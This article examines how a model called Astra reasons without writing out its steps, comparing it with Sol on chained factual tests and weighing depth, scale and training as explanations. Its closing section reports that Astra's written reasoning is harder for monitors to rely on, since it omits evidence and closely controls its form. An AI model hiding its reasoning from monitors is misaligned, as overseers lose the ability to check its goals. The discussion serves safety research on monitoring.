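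Astra answered chained lookups of up to ten steps perfectly. If the prompt lists all the links, as in the company example earlier, path doubling needs only about five layers for ten steps, so any modern model has enough depth. Path doubling doesn't suit questions about real-world facts, so they are a harder test.

In an informal test after the launch, an outside researcher wrote 24 questions, mostly of this kind, and put each one to Astra and Sol at least 20 times. One group of questions ended with a chemical element. To identify it, the model had to count the letters in the surname of an inventor who has an airport named after them. When the question named the city that the airport serves, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When a clue about a river replaced the city's name, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. The longest version began with a clue about a famous scientist's birthplace,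 and on it Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

The researcher judged that Astra can manage about four or five steps and Sol two or three. The test was small and unsystematic, but its questions were new, so contamination is less likely to explain the whole gain. A person who knew the facts could answer the longest of these questions in a couple of minutes, so Astra's 30-minute horizon in mathematics does not carry over to chains of facts.

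### Testing the explanations

OpenAI and outside commentators have offered several explanations for Astra's gains. The table separates those that could account for the results without written reasoning from those that could not.

| Explanation | Could it raise scores without written reasoning? | Could it raise the ARC-AGI-3 score? |
|---|---|---|
| More layers or loops | Yes, by adding hidden steps | Yes, by improving each decision |
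| A larger model | Yes, by storing more facts and methods | Yes |
| Better data and reinforcement learning | Yes, by making better use of the same layers | Yes |
| Longer written reasoning | No | Yes |
| The harness | No | Yes |

Longer written reasoning explains much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, but it can't explain gains on tests that don't allow it. The harness can't explain them either, because each of those tests is a single question and answer. Written reasoning probably did help on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. It mattered much less in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". Even at that setting, ARC-AGI-3 is not a test of hidden reasoning, because a model can still write notes and learn from the result of each action.

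Adding layers or loops is the most direct way to fit more steps into a forward pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from *Think Fast* that open-weight models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT horizon. By that rule, the horizon grows with the number of layers raised to the power 2.64, so going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to 30.9 would take about 2.3 times as many layers.

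Repeating a layer may help less than adding a new one. In the fit by Schwethelm and colleagues, running a layer *r* times was equivalent to having *r*^0.46 separate layers. The table applies both rules to Sol's 3.6-minute horizon.

| Astra's depth relative to Sol's | Predicted horizon with new layers | Predicted horizon with repeated layers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
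| Twice | 22 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Four times | 2.3 hours | 19 minutes |

These predictions are very rough. The deeper open-weight models were usually larger too, so the 1.3 rule probably exaggerates the effect of depth alone. The discount for repeated layers is based on average loss on ordinary text, and loops might help more on questions that need several steps. Even so, Pachocki's "factor of two" does not rule out depth as a major cause, because by this calculation a modest increase in depth could go with a large increase in the horizon.

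Loops would also suit the chained factual questions, since a second pass can retry a failed lookup. But no published experiment has compared the no-CoT horizons of looped and ordinary models with the same training, and the comparisons at equal compute found no sudden rise in reasoning scores.

*Think Fast* tested Astra with a list of numbers, counting up from 1, added to the end of each question. With 500 numbers, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points, from 77% to about 90%. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel during the same forward pass. Because they add almost nothing to serial depth, the result suggests that Astra's ability to reason without writing out its steps depends partly on how much it can compute in parallel. On one other test the numbers lowered the score, and on several they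 made no difference.

**A larger model.** Astra may have more parameters than Sol, but OpenAI has not published the number for either model. More parameters would store more facts and methods, which could reduce the number of steps needed to solve a problem. The 25-point gain on GPQA Diamond without written reasoning fits this explanation, since those questions need a lot of scientific knowledge and looping does not add any. Better training would explain the gain equally well.

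Pachocki gives computing power most of the credit for progress in general. He describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and says progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computation. His claim is about progress over several years, so it does not establish that Astra was much larger than Sol.

**Better data and reinforcement learning.** In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits Astra's gains to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It also mentions targeted training for professional environments, which would explain some of the rise on AutomationBench. In his September essay, Pachocki says that models have become much smarter without written reasoning as pretraining has improved. Some engineers who write about model design agree that training explains most of Astra's success. They think Astra probably has loops, but that the loops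 contributed little.

Critics reply that "better training" does not identify a mechanism. If Astra can look up four or five facts in sequence where Sol managed two or three, something must let it fit more lookups into one forward pass. Reinforcement learning usually raises scores through longer written reasoning, which these tests do not allow.

The reply is right about written reasoning, but it does not show that Astra must be deeper. Training can move an intermediate result to an earlier layer, which leaves more layers for the next step. A better-trained model might also reach the answer by association or recognise a familiar type of problem. The size of the change counts against training as the only cause. The estimate for top models stayed between three and four minutes from December 2025 until Sol, despite several rounds of better training, then rose almost ninefold in one release.

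The public evidence doesn't show how much of the gain came from depth and how much from training. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the executed depth of both Astra and Sol. A stronger test would compare Astra with a model that has the same data, training computation and number of parameters but no loops, and score both without written reasoning. Running Astra with fewer loops would be less informative, because a looped model stopped early performs worse than a good ordinary model.

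### Why unwritten reasoning worries people who monitor models

Developers read models' written reasoning to check for unintended goals, but they can't read the steps a model takes inside a forward pass. Greenblatt worries that the number of loops could be a "dial". Pachocki's statement is compatible with a model that OpenAI runs at a low depth now but could run much deeper with little or no extra training. The risk depends on the design, since Huginn can run more loops than usual without losing accuracy, while Ouro gets worse. Geoffrey Irving, who has consulted experts in circuit complexity, argues that a limit on hidden depth is useful only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds offers no real protection. Others worry about setting a precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and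 called for an industry standard. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

OpenAI found in tests that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need, and the gap narrows when Astra reasons at length. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Astra can also follow instructions about the form of its reasoning much more closely. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this greater control, although it found that the control rises with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause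 of the lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI plays down how much has been lost. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.
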